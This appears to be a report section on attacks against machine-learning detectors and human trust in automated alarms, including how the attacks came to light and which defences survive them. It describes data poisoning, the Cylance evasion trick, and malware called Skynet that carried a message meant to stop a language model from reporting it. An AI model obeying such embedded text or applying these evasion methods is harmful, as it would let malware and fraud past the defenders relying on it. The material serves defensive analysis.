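Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and these reports can influence what the filter learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate, a technique the poisoning literature calls label flipping. Bursztein, an anti-abuse researcher at Google, counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Google had the data to recognise these attempts, but Bursztein does not say how much extra spam, if any, got through.

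In another case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files for ransom. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, somebody had used a program that rewrites code to turn one original file into many variants, then uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compile time. Some wouldn't run but were still labelled as the same ransomware.

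AVID classifies the case as poisoning, but the evidence shows only that samples with questionable labels entered the shared data. It is not known whether any detector then learned from them and made worse decisions, or who uploaded them and why.

In a 2026 study, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues put tiny malicious patterns into harmless programs, which led antivirus products to label the programs as malware. Machine-learning detectors often take their training labels from those products, so they can learn the same error. This was a demonstration by researchers, like the laboratory poisoning of malware classifiers, but it relies on the same trust between companies that real attackers abused in 2013.

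### Getting past a model that is already trained

Criminals have used evasion attacks against spam and malware filters for years. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled a hidden first attachment with the names of reputable websites, hoping they would make the filter less likely to classify the message as spam.

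Underground services also sell this work. They test a customer's malware against all the antivirus products or disguise it until none of them detects it, and some offer a warranty. This gives customers the kind of feedback that, according to elShehaby and Matrawy, an outsider attacking a network detector lacks. Antivirus products are easier to practise on than network detectors because anyone can install a copy.

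The best-documented evasion of a commercial neural network was a demonstration by the Australian company Skylight Cyber, which announced in July 2019 that it could get malware past CylancePROTECT. The product's model had developed a bias in favour of a popular video game. When the researchers added harmless text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product missed almost 90% of them, according to SC Media.

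The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. The attack required no gradient computation, and the center judged the effort to be low because the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the trick defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances, so it was not the "universal" bypass the researchers had announced. Other components, it said, monitored memory and scripts. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features for similar tricks.

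A simple alteration often fooled the model, which supports the view that learned detectors are easy to evade. But testing one component doesn't measure how often the malware would have run undetected on a customer's computer. Neither BlackBerry nor the CERT Coordination Center reports that criminals used the method.

A more recent attempt was real but failed. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes malware called Skynet that carried a message for language models. The message was supposed to stop a model from reporting malware when an analyst asked it to examine the file. It did not work on any of the models the security company Check Point tried. Skynet may have been unfinished, since it displayed the collected files on the screen and never sent them to its author.

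### A meeting where nobody else was real

The most expensive case involving cloned voices deceived an employee rather than a security system. In January 2024, a clerk in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting the clerk to a video conference about confidential transactions. Police told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues but were all fake. The clerk then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

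The clerk was suspicious at first. The fraud came to light when the clerk checked with head office, about a week after the first contact. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm behind the Sydney Opera* (Prakash, 2024) reports that Arup later confirmed the criminals had used fake voices and images, and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised.

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* (June 2024) says police believed that the criminals had made the video in advance from public clips of the executive. There was no interaction during the meeting. The criminals gave their instruction, ended the call on a pretext and sent the payment details by text message. Later accounts often contradict this by describing the meeting as live. *Deepfake Risks in Manufacturing Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the security company CYFIRMA, calls it "a live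 video call".

The criminals in this case needed a recording, a pretext and an employee with the authority to pay, but not software that could hold a conversation in a cloned voice. A single unexpected question of the kind Barrington and colleagues recommend would probably have exposed them.

Hong Kong's police began counting deepfake fraud separately in 2023 and had recorded only three cases by the end of May 2024. In one, a fake finance chief persuaded an employee of a trading company to transfer nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes. In another, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans totalling HK$200,000. The loan case may come closer to an attack on an automated check, but the government does not say whether software or staff compared the faces.

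### What a survey of security chiefs can show

Surveys make the problem look much larger. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a poll of chief information security officers (CISOs) by the research company Gartner. In the past year, 41% reported attempts to deceive an employee by phone and 36% reported attempts by video call, while 79% had seen at least one case of fraudulent email.

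This survey counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, so a company whose receptionist hung up on a clumsy fake counts the same as one that paid out millions. The percentages are shares of companies, so they can't show what share of calls are fake. A company may appear in both the phone and the video figure.

Security chiefs also can't easily tell whether a voice was cloned. Müller and Choong's listeners called more than a third of real voices fake, so some of the reported deepfakes may have been genuine calls. The survey also misses every clone that nobody noticed. It shows that security chiefs often believe they are facing this kind of fraud, but it can't measure how common the fraud is.

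Growth rates can mislead in a similar way, since a tenfold rise can mean an increase from one case to ten. The question that prompted the Hong Kong government's statement cited a study reporting that deepfake scams had risen tenfold in a year. CYFIRMA quotes a 1,210% rise in AI-driven fraud during 2025, a figure from Pindrop, which sells fraud detection.

Complaints to the police are a narrower measure, but they concern particular losses. According to FBI figures that CYFIRMA quotes, US victims lost $3.046 billion in 2025 to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for just over $30 million of this, or about 1%. The true share could be larger, because victims may not know that a criminal used AI to write an email or produce a voice.

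### False orders and false employees

Evidence that cloned voices have been used to control machinery is much weaker than evidence that they have been used for fraud. In their survey, Hatami and colleagues warn that a cloned voice could impersonate an authorised operator. They also refer to false voice orders in vehicle control centres, citing a general review of connected vehicles that Sadaf and colleagues published in 2023. Because a review is a secondary source, the claim remains unconfirmed without a first-hand account of who received the orders, when, and what the vehicles did. The takeover of a Unitree robot by speech is better documented, but it was a demonstration and needed no cloned voice.

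The cases CYFIRMA lists as observed in or near manufacturing concern money and jobs. It knows of no large, publicly attributed case involving fake inspection footage or forged quality certificates.

Getting hired under a false identity can give an attacker access from the inside. North Korean workers have used false identities to obtain remote technical jobs at US companies, and one scheme reached more than 300 companies, including an aerospace manufacturer. Some applicants now alter their faces live during video interviews. In July 2026, eleven countries issued a joint alert about manipulated video in job interviews.

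The security training company KnowBe4 hired an engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check using a photograph altered with AI. The deception worked on people, but software that monitors employees' computers raised an alarm when the new engineer began transferring suspicious files soon after receiving a company computer. A patient insider at a plant would be harder to catch, and could have the access to archived data that attackers have in many poisoning experiments.

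### AI on the attacker's side

Real attacks on industrial sites have involved AI, but as the attacker's tool rather than as the system being deceived. On 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, which water, energy, food and manufacturing companies use. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) explains that the attackers search for controllers reachable from the internet and use AI-generated scripts to break in. They can then read and change the controller's memory and program. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly studying their targets to prepare for later disruption.

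The attackers use AI to help build tools that imitate legitimate monitoring software, so that security teams overlook them. This resembles evasion, because an anomaly detector that accepted the tools' traffic as normal would have been deceived, but the magazine mentions no learned detector. In May, the same magazine reported that the industrial security company Dragos had warned of another AI-assisted intrusion, in which attackers used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic against critical infrastructure.

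These attacks support the argument that attackers take the easiest route. When a controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet, attackers don't need to study a detector, forge consistent readings or clone a dispatcher's voice. Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, similarly concluded from the advisory that better AI detection would not be enough, and that companies should first remove the attackers' path to critical systems.

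### Rare, or unnoticed?

Few attacks on learned detectors have been confirmed. Attackers may seldom try, or they may succeed without anyone finding out. How each confirmed case became known helps to decide between these explanations.

| Case | Status | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's false detections | Confirmed attack, culprit unknown | Customers complained about blocked printer software |
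| Gmail's false reports | Confirmed attempts, effect unknown | The reports arrived in huge numbers |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Confirmed uploads, effect on detectors unknown | McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports |
| Skynet malware | Confirmed attempt, failed in tests | Researchers examined the malware |
| Cylance bypass | Researcher demonstration | The researchers published it |
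| Sabotage by Kaspersky | Allegation, denied | Two anonymous former employees spoke to Reuters |
| Arup fraud | Confirmed attack on a person | The victim checked with head office |
| Vehicle control centres | Unconfirmed claim | A survey cited a general review |

The poisoning attempts in the table were all easy to notice because they involved sudden floods of data or caused false alarms that annoyed customers. An attacker who poisoned a detector to make it miss something would generate no complaints, and one who used a few hundred records would not cause a flood. The known cases therefore provide little evidence about the less noticeable attacks that would matter most to a plant.

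Microsoft's investigation shows how hard it is to look for such attacks afterwards. After finding the doctored files, Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that somebody had used Microsoft's antivirus software to attack a chosen program. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Few water utilities could search as thoroughly, and many keep no copy of the data an outside supplier used to train their detector.

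The lack of known cases is still some evidence that such attacks are not widespread. Suppose that investigators recognise one deceived detector in ten, and that each case is independent. The chance that none became known would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after ten attacks, and about 4% after 30. The lack of known cases would then be good evidence against a large number of attacks but poor evidence against a handful. If investigators recognised only one in a hundred, the chance that all 30 attacks stayed hidden would be about 74%.

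Access probably explains much of the difference between industries. Anyone can send a file to VirusTotal or mark an email as "not spam", so trying to poison those systems takes little effort and can fail without consequences. To poison a system in an industrial plant, an attacker must first break in or get hired, and by then there may be an easier way to do damage. Most of the lack of reported cases from plants is therefore more likely to be because such attacks are rare. That explanation is less convincing for state-backed intruders who have already spent months inside a network and want to stay there, because they have a reason to stop the detector from raising alarms.

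## What manipulation does to trust in automated decisions

An intruder can keep a plant's staff from reacting by deceiving a detector they trust too much, or by getting them to trust the detector too little and ignore it when it is right.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that human-factors researchers call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and that false alarms often cause disuse. Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, for example by stopping a healthy pump after a false alarm. In an error of omission, they miss a problem that the software did not flag.

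### Flooding the control room

Attackers can cause disuse through the flood of false alarms that Cary and Cebul warn about. Small changes to the sensor data trigger alarms while the plant runs normally. After enough fruitless checks, the staff will probably make the detector less sensitive or stop responding to it.

Attackers can make an anomaly detector raise false alarms by altering the readings it receives. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Evasion Attacks with Physical Constraints on Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detectors*, trained an autoencoder on recordings of attacks on pumps and valves, then used it to make normal readings look anomalous. In two water datasets, the detector went from labelling every normal sample correctly to labelling every one as an attack. The altered readings stayed close to the true state of the plant and could exceed the alarm threshold only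 slightly. An engineer who checked the equipment would therefore probably decide the threshold was too low and raise it, which would let more real attacks through.

That experiment involved no operators, so the staff's reaction is a prediction. Cary and Cebul also point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening. Those alarms came from a real emergency, so they show that alarms can overwhelm people, but not that people would learn to ignore alarms after weeks of false ones. Triggering many false alarms is also risky for the attacker, because an engineer who investigates them may find the forged readings.

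### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, a detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) is low even if no one manipulates the detector. Manipulation can lower it further. Suppose a detector checks a plant in one-minute windows, and one window in 10,000 contains an attack. A million windows, or nearly two years of operation, then include 100 that contain an attack.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
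|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally (80% recall, 0.1% false-alarm rate) | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Poisoned (recall falls to 30%) | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Flooded (false-alarm rate rises to 1%) | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Poisoned and flooded | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

Flooding is obvious because the staff go from one or two alarms a day to about 15. Poisoning removes only 50 alarms in two years, or one a fortnight, even though it makes the detector miss 70% of the attack windows.

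*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to computer networks. Its example is a network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them produced by intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that staff would ignore every alarm at that rate, but he did not test this.

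By the same calculation, 99.998% of the windows without an alarm in the table are free of attacks when the detector works normally, and 99.993% when it is poisoned. Staff therefore learn from experience that alarms are usually wrong and that silence is almost always right, even after an attacker has ruined the detector.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises the classic laboratory studies by Bliss, Getty and others. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. They responded more slowly to unreliable alarms because they took time to check them. If they could not check, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all.

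If plant staff matched their responses in this way, they would act on about one alarm in 13 from the working detector in the table and one in 125 from the flooded one. These estimates extrapolate the finding well beyond the range the researchers tested. Staff who can investigate an alarm should also do better than people who have to guess.

In the 2023 experiment, 51 participants recruited at a US university each judged 50 alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. They could investigate the alarms with the help of a guide that listed travel times and innocent explanations. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

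The median participant caught 83% of the real threats in the first group and 86% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group took 40% longer. Only a third of the alarms its median participant passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the first group.

That last result is mostly due to the second group seeing fewer real alarms, not to worse judgement. It saw 7 among its 50, while the first group saw 25. If both groups had judged each alarm equally well, about 39% of the alarms the second group passed on would have been real. The actual average was 42%, and both groups classified about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The false alarms took up the second group's time but did little measurable harm to its judgement.

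However, the sessions lasted less than an hour, while a flood could go on for weeks. The experiment's false-alarm levels may also have been too low to show a loss. An earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails only when 99% of emails were harmless. In the table, flooding raises the false share of alarms from 93% to 99%.

Even careful review lowers the detection rate. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of having an analyst who is right 90% of the time check every alert. The chance that a false alarm leads to action falls from 12.6% under minimal review to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst dismisses some real attacks. The calculation assumes that the analyst stays equally accurate however many alerts arrive, so its results are too optimistic for a flood of alerts.

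### Pilots who turned the warnings down

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) asked 30 airline pilots to fly a simulated route on which an attacker faked nearby aircraft. The collision-avoidance system responded with instructions to climb or descend, which pilots must normally follow within seconds.

Of the 30 pilots, 26 switched the system to a lower setting. Fifteen kept its traffic warnings but switched off the instructions, and 11 put it on standby, which stops it from detecting other aircraft. Those who first switched off the instructions did so after an average of four or five false instructions. Three of the four pilots who left the system fully on suspected that the alerts were false but thought a lower setting was too risky. The fourth did not know that the instructions could be switched off.

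In a second scenario, false ground-proximity warnings sounded as the plane came in to land. Two thirds of the pilots abandoned the first approach, as their training required when in doubt. Twelve pilots eventually switched the warning system off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

These results support the prediction that false alarms can lead trained people to disable a safety system. It is hard to call that response a mistake, because the warnings were false and repeated sudden climbs could have injured passengers or set off alerts in other aircraft. But a pilot who switched the system to standby would have had no warning of a real aircraft on a collision course.

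The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, which may have made them quicker to doubt the equipment. They also flew without a full crew. All 30 said they would have responded to the collision alerts the same way in a real aircraft.

### When the software wrongly clears a threat

People check an alarm more carefully than an all-clear. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own AI tool for sorting suspicious emails. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI, while another saw the tool's verdicts and reasons. The tool had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons.

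| Reversed verdict | Analysts' errors with AI | Analysts' errors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, so the analysts did not simply accept the tool's alarms. In the second row, a false all-clear made them much more likely to miss a threat. Part of that increase may come from the order of the emails, because the group with AI saw the supposed threats first and the wrongly cleared email later, while the other group saw everything in random order.

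Trusting the tool made sense on average. Bono had told the analysts, correctly, that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Using the tool's original verdicts and having analysts review only the emails it flagged raised the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93. But reliability measured on ordinary emails is weak evidence of how the tool will handle an email that an attacker has designed to pass.

Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the tool clears, because they usually agree with it. This saves time when the tool's errors are accidental. But if an attacker can get a malicious email cleared, skipping review removes a check that caught 54% of the wrongly cleared threats.

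*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an experiment on general tasks, found that people often accepted an AI's wrong suggestions. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But the questions were hard, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. The AI's help did not significantly lower accuracy on the questions it got wrong, so adopting a bad suggestion often replaced one error with another.

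For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks. As they handed more work to language models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying on the models. Many raised the risks of data poisoning and hidden instructions to the model without being asked. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection, but they strongly favoured adopting them elsewhere and felt that competition left them little choice.

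People may act differently under pressure from how they tell an interviewer they would. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that analysts in one such centre used for four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of the reports for which they consulted it, and grew more comfortable trusting it as they adapted it to their needs. Their trust could be justified or excessive. Use was voluntary, and frequent reuse does not show that the output was correct.

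### After someone discovers the poisoning

A successful evasion affects the decisions for which the attacker altered the input. Poisoning changes the model, so it casts doubt on every decision made since the bad data entered training.

Suppose a plant learns in June that an intruder tampered with its attack detector's training archive in January. Over those five months, the detector classified about 216,000 one-minute windows. If one window in 10,000 contained an attack, there were about 22 attack windows. An unpoisoned detector with 80% recall would have missed about four of them. The poisoned one, with 30% recall, missed about 15, and nobody knows which of the windows it marked as normal contained those attacks.

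The plant could run the stored readings through a clean model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this check would produce more than 200 false alarms to investigate, months after the physical evidence has gone. The check would also fail if the intruder had forged the stored readings. If the plant retrained its detector during those months, missed attacks may have entered later training sets as normal data.

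The first difficulty is finding out when the manipulation began. Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* that traditional security assessments seldom examine where training data or ready-made models came from. Without a record of these origins, engineers cannot tell which earlier version of the model is safe.

Each way of recovering has its own cost:

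- *Retraining* may take only seconds or minutes of computing for a simple detector. The expensive part is collecting data that people have verified as clean, perhaps by checking instruments by hand over a full cycle of the process.
- *Rollback* to an earlier model is fast if the plant kept a copy. But the process may have changed since then, so the old model may raise many false alarms, just when the staff have reason to doubt it.
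- *Manual operation* needs more people on shift, and they need skills that may have faded while software did the work. If the detector only raises alarms, the plant can keep running without it, but somebody has to watch for attacks by other means.

Kulothungan and colleagues also note that operators cannot patch some critical devices while they are running. If the compromised model is inside such a device, the plant may have to work around it until the next planned shutdown.

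### Real orders that sound fake

Operators who expect cloned voices could dismiss real orders, just as false alarms can lead them to ignore a detector. Listeners in the online voice game became more suspicious of real voices, but operators can also judge an order by whether it fits the state of the plant.

An attacker could exploit operators' suspicion by making several clumsy fake calls and letting the operators expose them. When the real dispatcher then called with an urgent order, the operator might hesitate or hang up. This would be like alarm flooding, but with voice calls, and it would not require a good voice clone.

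Ignoring an order to open a breaker prevents a blackout if the order is false, but may leave a damaged line energised if it is real. Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Irfan recommends slower approvals and confirmation through a separate channel when a message's origin is unclear. Those precautions would expose many false orders, but they would also help an attacker whose only aim is to delay real ones.

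### Does trust collapse?

The pilots came closest to losing trust completely. After the false collision alerts, only 4 of the 30 said they would trust that system later in the flight. But their distrust was sometimes selective. In a third scenario, the attacker shifted the radio signal that guides a plane down to the runway, and 26 pilots broke off their first landing. Eight of them worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the horizontal guidance from the same landing system. Nine others abandoned the landing system and used satellite navigation.

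The email analysts kept trusting all-clears even though they knew some would be wrong. This difference probably arises because a pilot who sees an empty sky learns that the alert was false, while an analyst who accepts a false all-clear sees nothing unusual. Manipulation that causes false alarms is therefore likely to reduce trust quickly, but manipulation that hides attacks may not affect trust until somebody discovers the damage.

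Smith and colleagues tested each attack on a single flight, so their results can't show whether the distrust would last. The classic studies give some reason to think trust would recover, since people adjusted their responses to the reliability researchers told them to expect. A plant that repaired its detector could publish new test results, and staff who believed them might respond.

Staff would not regain justified trust through daily experience alone. In the earlier example, repairing the poisoned detector raises its recall from 30% to 80%, but staff would see only one more alarm a fortnight, and 93% of alarms would still be false. They would notice the improvement only if they saw the detector catch attacks they already knew about.

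## Which safeguards still work when the detector is deceived

A safeguard can still work when the detector is deceived if it relies on information or equipment the attacker has not reached. For example, a float switch that cuts power to a pump when a tank is nearly full will work whatever the detector reports. Few safeguards are this separate from the detector, and each can fail in a different way.

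### A water balance

A tank's level has to agree with the water flowing in and out, so software can predict it from the flow meters:

expected level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 5 square metres starts at a level of 2 metres, with an inflow of 4 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 3. After an hour the level should be 2 + (4 − 3) × 1 / 5 = 2.2 metres. If an attacker holds the reported level at 2 metres, it will be 20 centimetres below the expected level.

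The software then compares this gap with the largest gap that instrument error could explain. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1%, the two errors together come to at most 0.07 cubic metres an hour, or 1.4 centimetres of level. Two level readings, each accurate to a centimetre, add up to 2 more centimetres. The actual gap is far above the total of 3.4 centimetres, so the software raises an alarm.

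Retraining can't change the rule, so slow poisoning has no effect on it. An attacker can still hide within the instrument error. The reported level can fall behind the real one by 1.4 centimetres an hour without triggering an alarm, which would hide a half-metre difference in about a day and a half. Comparing over several days doesn't help, because a badly calibrated meter's error adds up at the same rate. More accurate meters and occasional measurements by hand would help.

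The balance also fails if the attacker forges a matching flow reading, here an inflow of 3 cubic metres an hour. To expose that forgery, engineers need other evidence, such as the pump's power consumption. A leak or an unmetered drain will set off false alarms. Most other equipment in a plant is harder to model than a tank. In their survey, Hatami and colleagues rate the detection of forged sensor data as immature and name physical modelling as the main gap.

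### Equipment that shuts the process down

Many hazardous industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, which stops the process when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. Ideally it has its own sensors, controller, and valves or switches.

Keeping the safety system separate from the detector matters more than the quality of either one. Suppose an attack gets past the detector 70% of the time, and the safety system fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.7% of attacks. If both rely on the same forged level sensor, they could both fail in 70%.

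An intruder can also attack the safety system itself. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia put malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. Staff had left a key-operated switch on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. The intrusion was discovered because the controllers hit a fault and shut the plant down.

A safety system can prevent an explosion by shutting the plant down, but the lost production may be all the attacker wants. When Kravchik and colleagues attacked a simulated chemical plant, their goal was to cause such a shutdown. A safety system also does not respond to damage that stays within its limits, such as a slightly low dose of disinfectant.

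CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They also want each plant's safety procedures to explain how to bypass or replace an AI system that has failed.

### Signed readings and signed archives

A sensor can digitally sign each reading with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If an intruder on the network changes 2.20 metres to 2.00, the signature no longer matches. Signing the time along with the value also exposes a replay of yesterday's readings.

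Signatures do not help if the attacker has taken over the sensor, because it will then put valid signatures on false readings. Much old equipment cannot sign anything, although a plant can add a small device beside the sensor to sign its readings.

Engineers can protect training data in a similar way. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend a hash for each dataset. A hash is a short code computed from the data that changes if any record changes. The agencies also want the original data signed, every revision signed by the person who made it, and all changes kept in a record that nobody can edit or delete. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers abort the training and audit the whole database.

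Hashes are particularly useful for data downloaded from the internet. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace their content. The agencies estimate that poisoning such a dataset costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in one case. Anyone who compares each downloaded file with its original hash can discard the replacements.

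A single hash for a plant's whole archive can show that data has changed, but not which data. Separate hashes for each day's data would show which days were affected. Neither method can show that a reading was true when it entered the archive. In slow poisoning, the false readings arrive through the plant's normal channels, so the data historian would sign them like any other readings.

The agencies suggest that gradual change is more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning. An operator who followed this rule would probably mistake the Boiling Frog attack for drift, because it was designed to look gradual. Another suggestion is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. That may dilute ordinary contamination, but it should do less against a backdoor.

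### Keeping a model to go back to

To be able to roll back a detector, engineers have to save and sign its model, its alarm threshold and the software that prepares its input together, because its decisions depend on all three. If they restore a clean model but leave a tampered threshold in place, the detector could miss as many attacks as before.

The saved versions must also go back to before the poisoning began. If a plant retrains every week and keeps the last 12 models, but the poisoning began 20 weeks ago, every saved version may be affected. Keeping one model per quarter indefinitely would be an inexpensive precaution, although testing these models on clean data will not rule out a backdoor.

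CISA and its partners advise plants to set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to systems without AI. For a detector, the fallback could be fixed alarm limits and more frequent rounds by staff. These would miss subtle attacks, but poisoning the model would not help an attacker evade them.

### Limits on what software may do alone

Suppose a model is allowed to change a pump's speed by at most 5 percentage points every ten minutes, and only between 40% and 80% of full speed. An attacker who deceives the model can't cause a sudden surge, but can still move the pump from one end of the range to the other in eight steps, which take little more than an hour. The limits of the range therefore matter more than the size of the step. The pump's controller should enforce both the range and the step size, since a limit inside the AI software may fail along with the model.

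CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. A deceived model can then give bad advice but can't move a valve. They also suggest contracts that let the operator switch off a vendor's AI features, and logs that record the AI's actions under its own identity so investigators can tell them apart from staff actions.

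A person who approves each action adds protection only if they look at something besides the model's output.

### Confirming a spoken order

An operator who receives an unexpected order can hang up and call the dispatcher on a number from the control room's own list. This works even against a perfect clone, because the attacker has copied the dispatcher's voice but does not control the dispatcher's telephone. It fails if the operator uses a number the caller supplied, or if the attacker has diverted the dispatcher's line. The operator also has to call before acting on the order, whereas the Arup clerk checked with head office only afterwards.

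Two-person approval, in which a second employee must agree before a breaker opens, works only if that employee checks separate information. The second employee may approve out of trust in an emergency, and a small plant may have only one qualified operator on the night shift.

An authenticated channel identifies the sender by a key or code, whatever the voice sounds like. The dispatcher might enter the order in a system that requires a login and a security token, or read out a one-time code. An impostor who tricks the dispatcher into revealing a code could use it for a false order, so it is safer to tie each code to one instruction. An encrypted radio proves which radio is calling but not who is holding it.

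NSA's *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, issued with the FBI and CISA in September 2023, recommends identity checks during live calls, including liveness tests and a second proof of identity, such as a one-time password, a PIN, known personal details or biometrics. Personal details and voice biometrics are weaker against a cloned voice, because criminals can steal the details and a clone is made to pass the biometrics. The agencies call the detection of fakes "a cat and mouse game", so anti-spoofing software can support these checks but should not replace them.

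They also describe an attempted fraud from May 2023. The caller imitated an executive on a poor WhatsApp line, suggested a Teams meeting, and then switched to text messages to press for a wire transfer. The target grew suspicious and broke off contact. If the company had accepted payment orders only through one authenticated channel, employees would not have needed to judge the voice.

### How timing limits the choice

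Hatami and colleagues rate confirmation through a separate channel as cheap and reliable but a nuisance for users, so they would reserve it for high-privilege actions. Their framework, SENTINEL, turns such trade-offs into six phases:

1. Describe the system's timing, computing resources and trust relationships, and the consequences of a failure.
2. Rank the threats by likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection.
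3. Discard defences that are too slow or need too much computing power, and rank the rest.
4. Arrange the chosen defences in layers that block bad input, detect attacks, respond to them and adapt to new ones.
5. Test the result in a laboratory, a simulation or a small pilot.
6. Monitor it and update it.

The third phase excludes the mains-frequency check for a protective relay, because the check needs at least 15 seconds of signal and the relay runs on a four-millisecond cycle. A faster computer would not help, because the differences in frequency take time to appear in the signal. Mains frequency in the United States normally stays within about 0.02 hertz of 60, and a wave at 60.02 hertz takes 50 seconds to gain one full cycle on a wave at 60. In four milliseconds, neither wave completes a quarter of a cycle.

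Software could compare the mains hum in a recording of the call with a log of the grid's frequency, which would expose an old recording or one from a different grid. "Open breaker fourteen" takes about two seconds to say, so the operator would have to keep the caller talking, but an order can usually wait 20 seconds. A match would not prove that the caller was genuine, because an attacker who calls live from a building on the same grid may have the right hum in the background.

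### The smart-grid case study

The survey's case study, *ANCHOR-Grid* (Hatami, Qu and colleagues, 2025), uses the same signal to authenticate data sent to digital twins. These are software copies of grid equipment that operators use for monitoring and simulation. Each packet carries frequency readings, typically one a second for ten seconds. The server compares them with its own readings and rejects the packet if their correlation is below 0.8. It then checks a signature to see whether anyone has altered the message.

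Suppose the server's last four readings differ from 60 hertz by 1, −2, 2 and −1 hundredths, and those in the packet by 1, −1, 2 and −2. Both sets average zero, so

correlation = (1 + 2 + 4 + 2) / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

and the packet passes. A forger who guessed −1, 2, 1 and −2 would score −0.1.

| Test | Detection rate or accuracy |
|---|---|
| One forged packet per 500 genuine ones | 99.8% |
| One forged packet per 50 genuine ones | 97.5% |
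| Replay of readings 5 seconds old | 94% |
| Replay of readings 120 seconds old | 98.5% |
| 5% noise added | 96.5% |
| 20% noise added | 88% |
| Network delay under 5 milliseconds | 99.9% |
| Network delay of 200 milliseconds | 95% |
| 5% of packets lost | 90% |

The false-alarm rate was 0.2% with one forged packet per 500 and 1.5% with one per 50. At the lower rate, 500 genuine packets produce an average of one false alarm and the single forgery produces about one real alarm, so about half of the alarms would be false. The paper's reported precision of 99.8% is possible at these rates only if the test contained a much larger share of forgeries.

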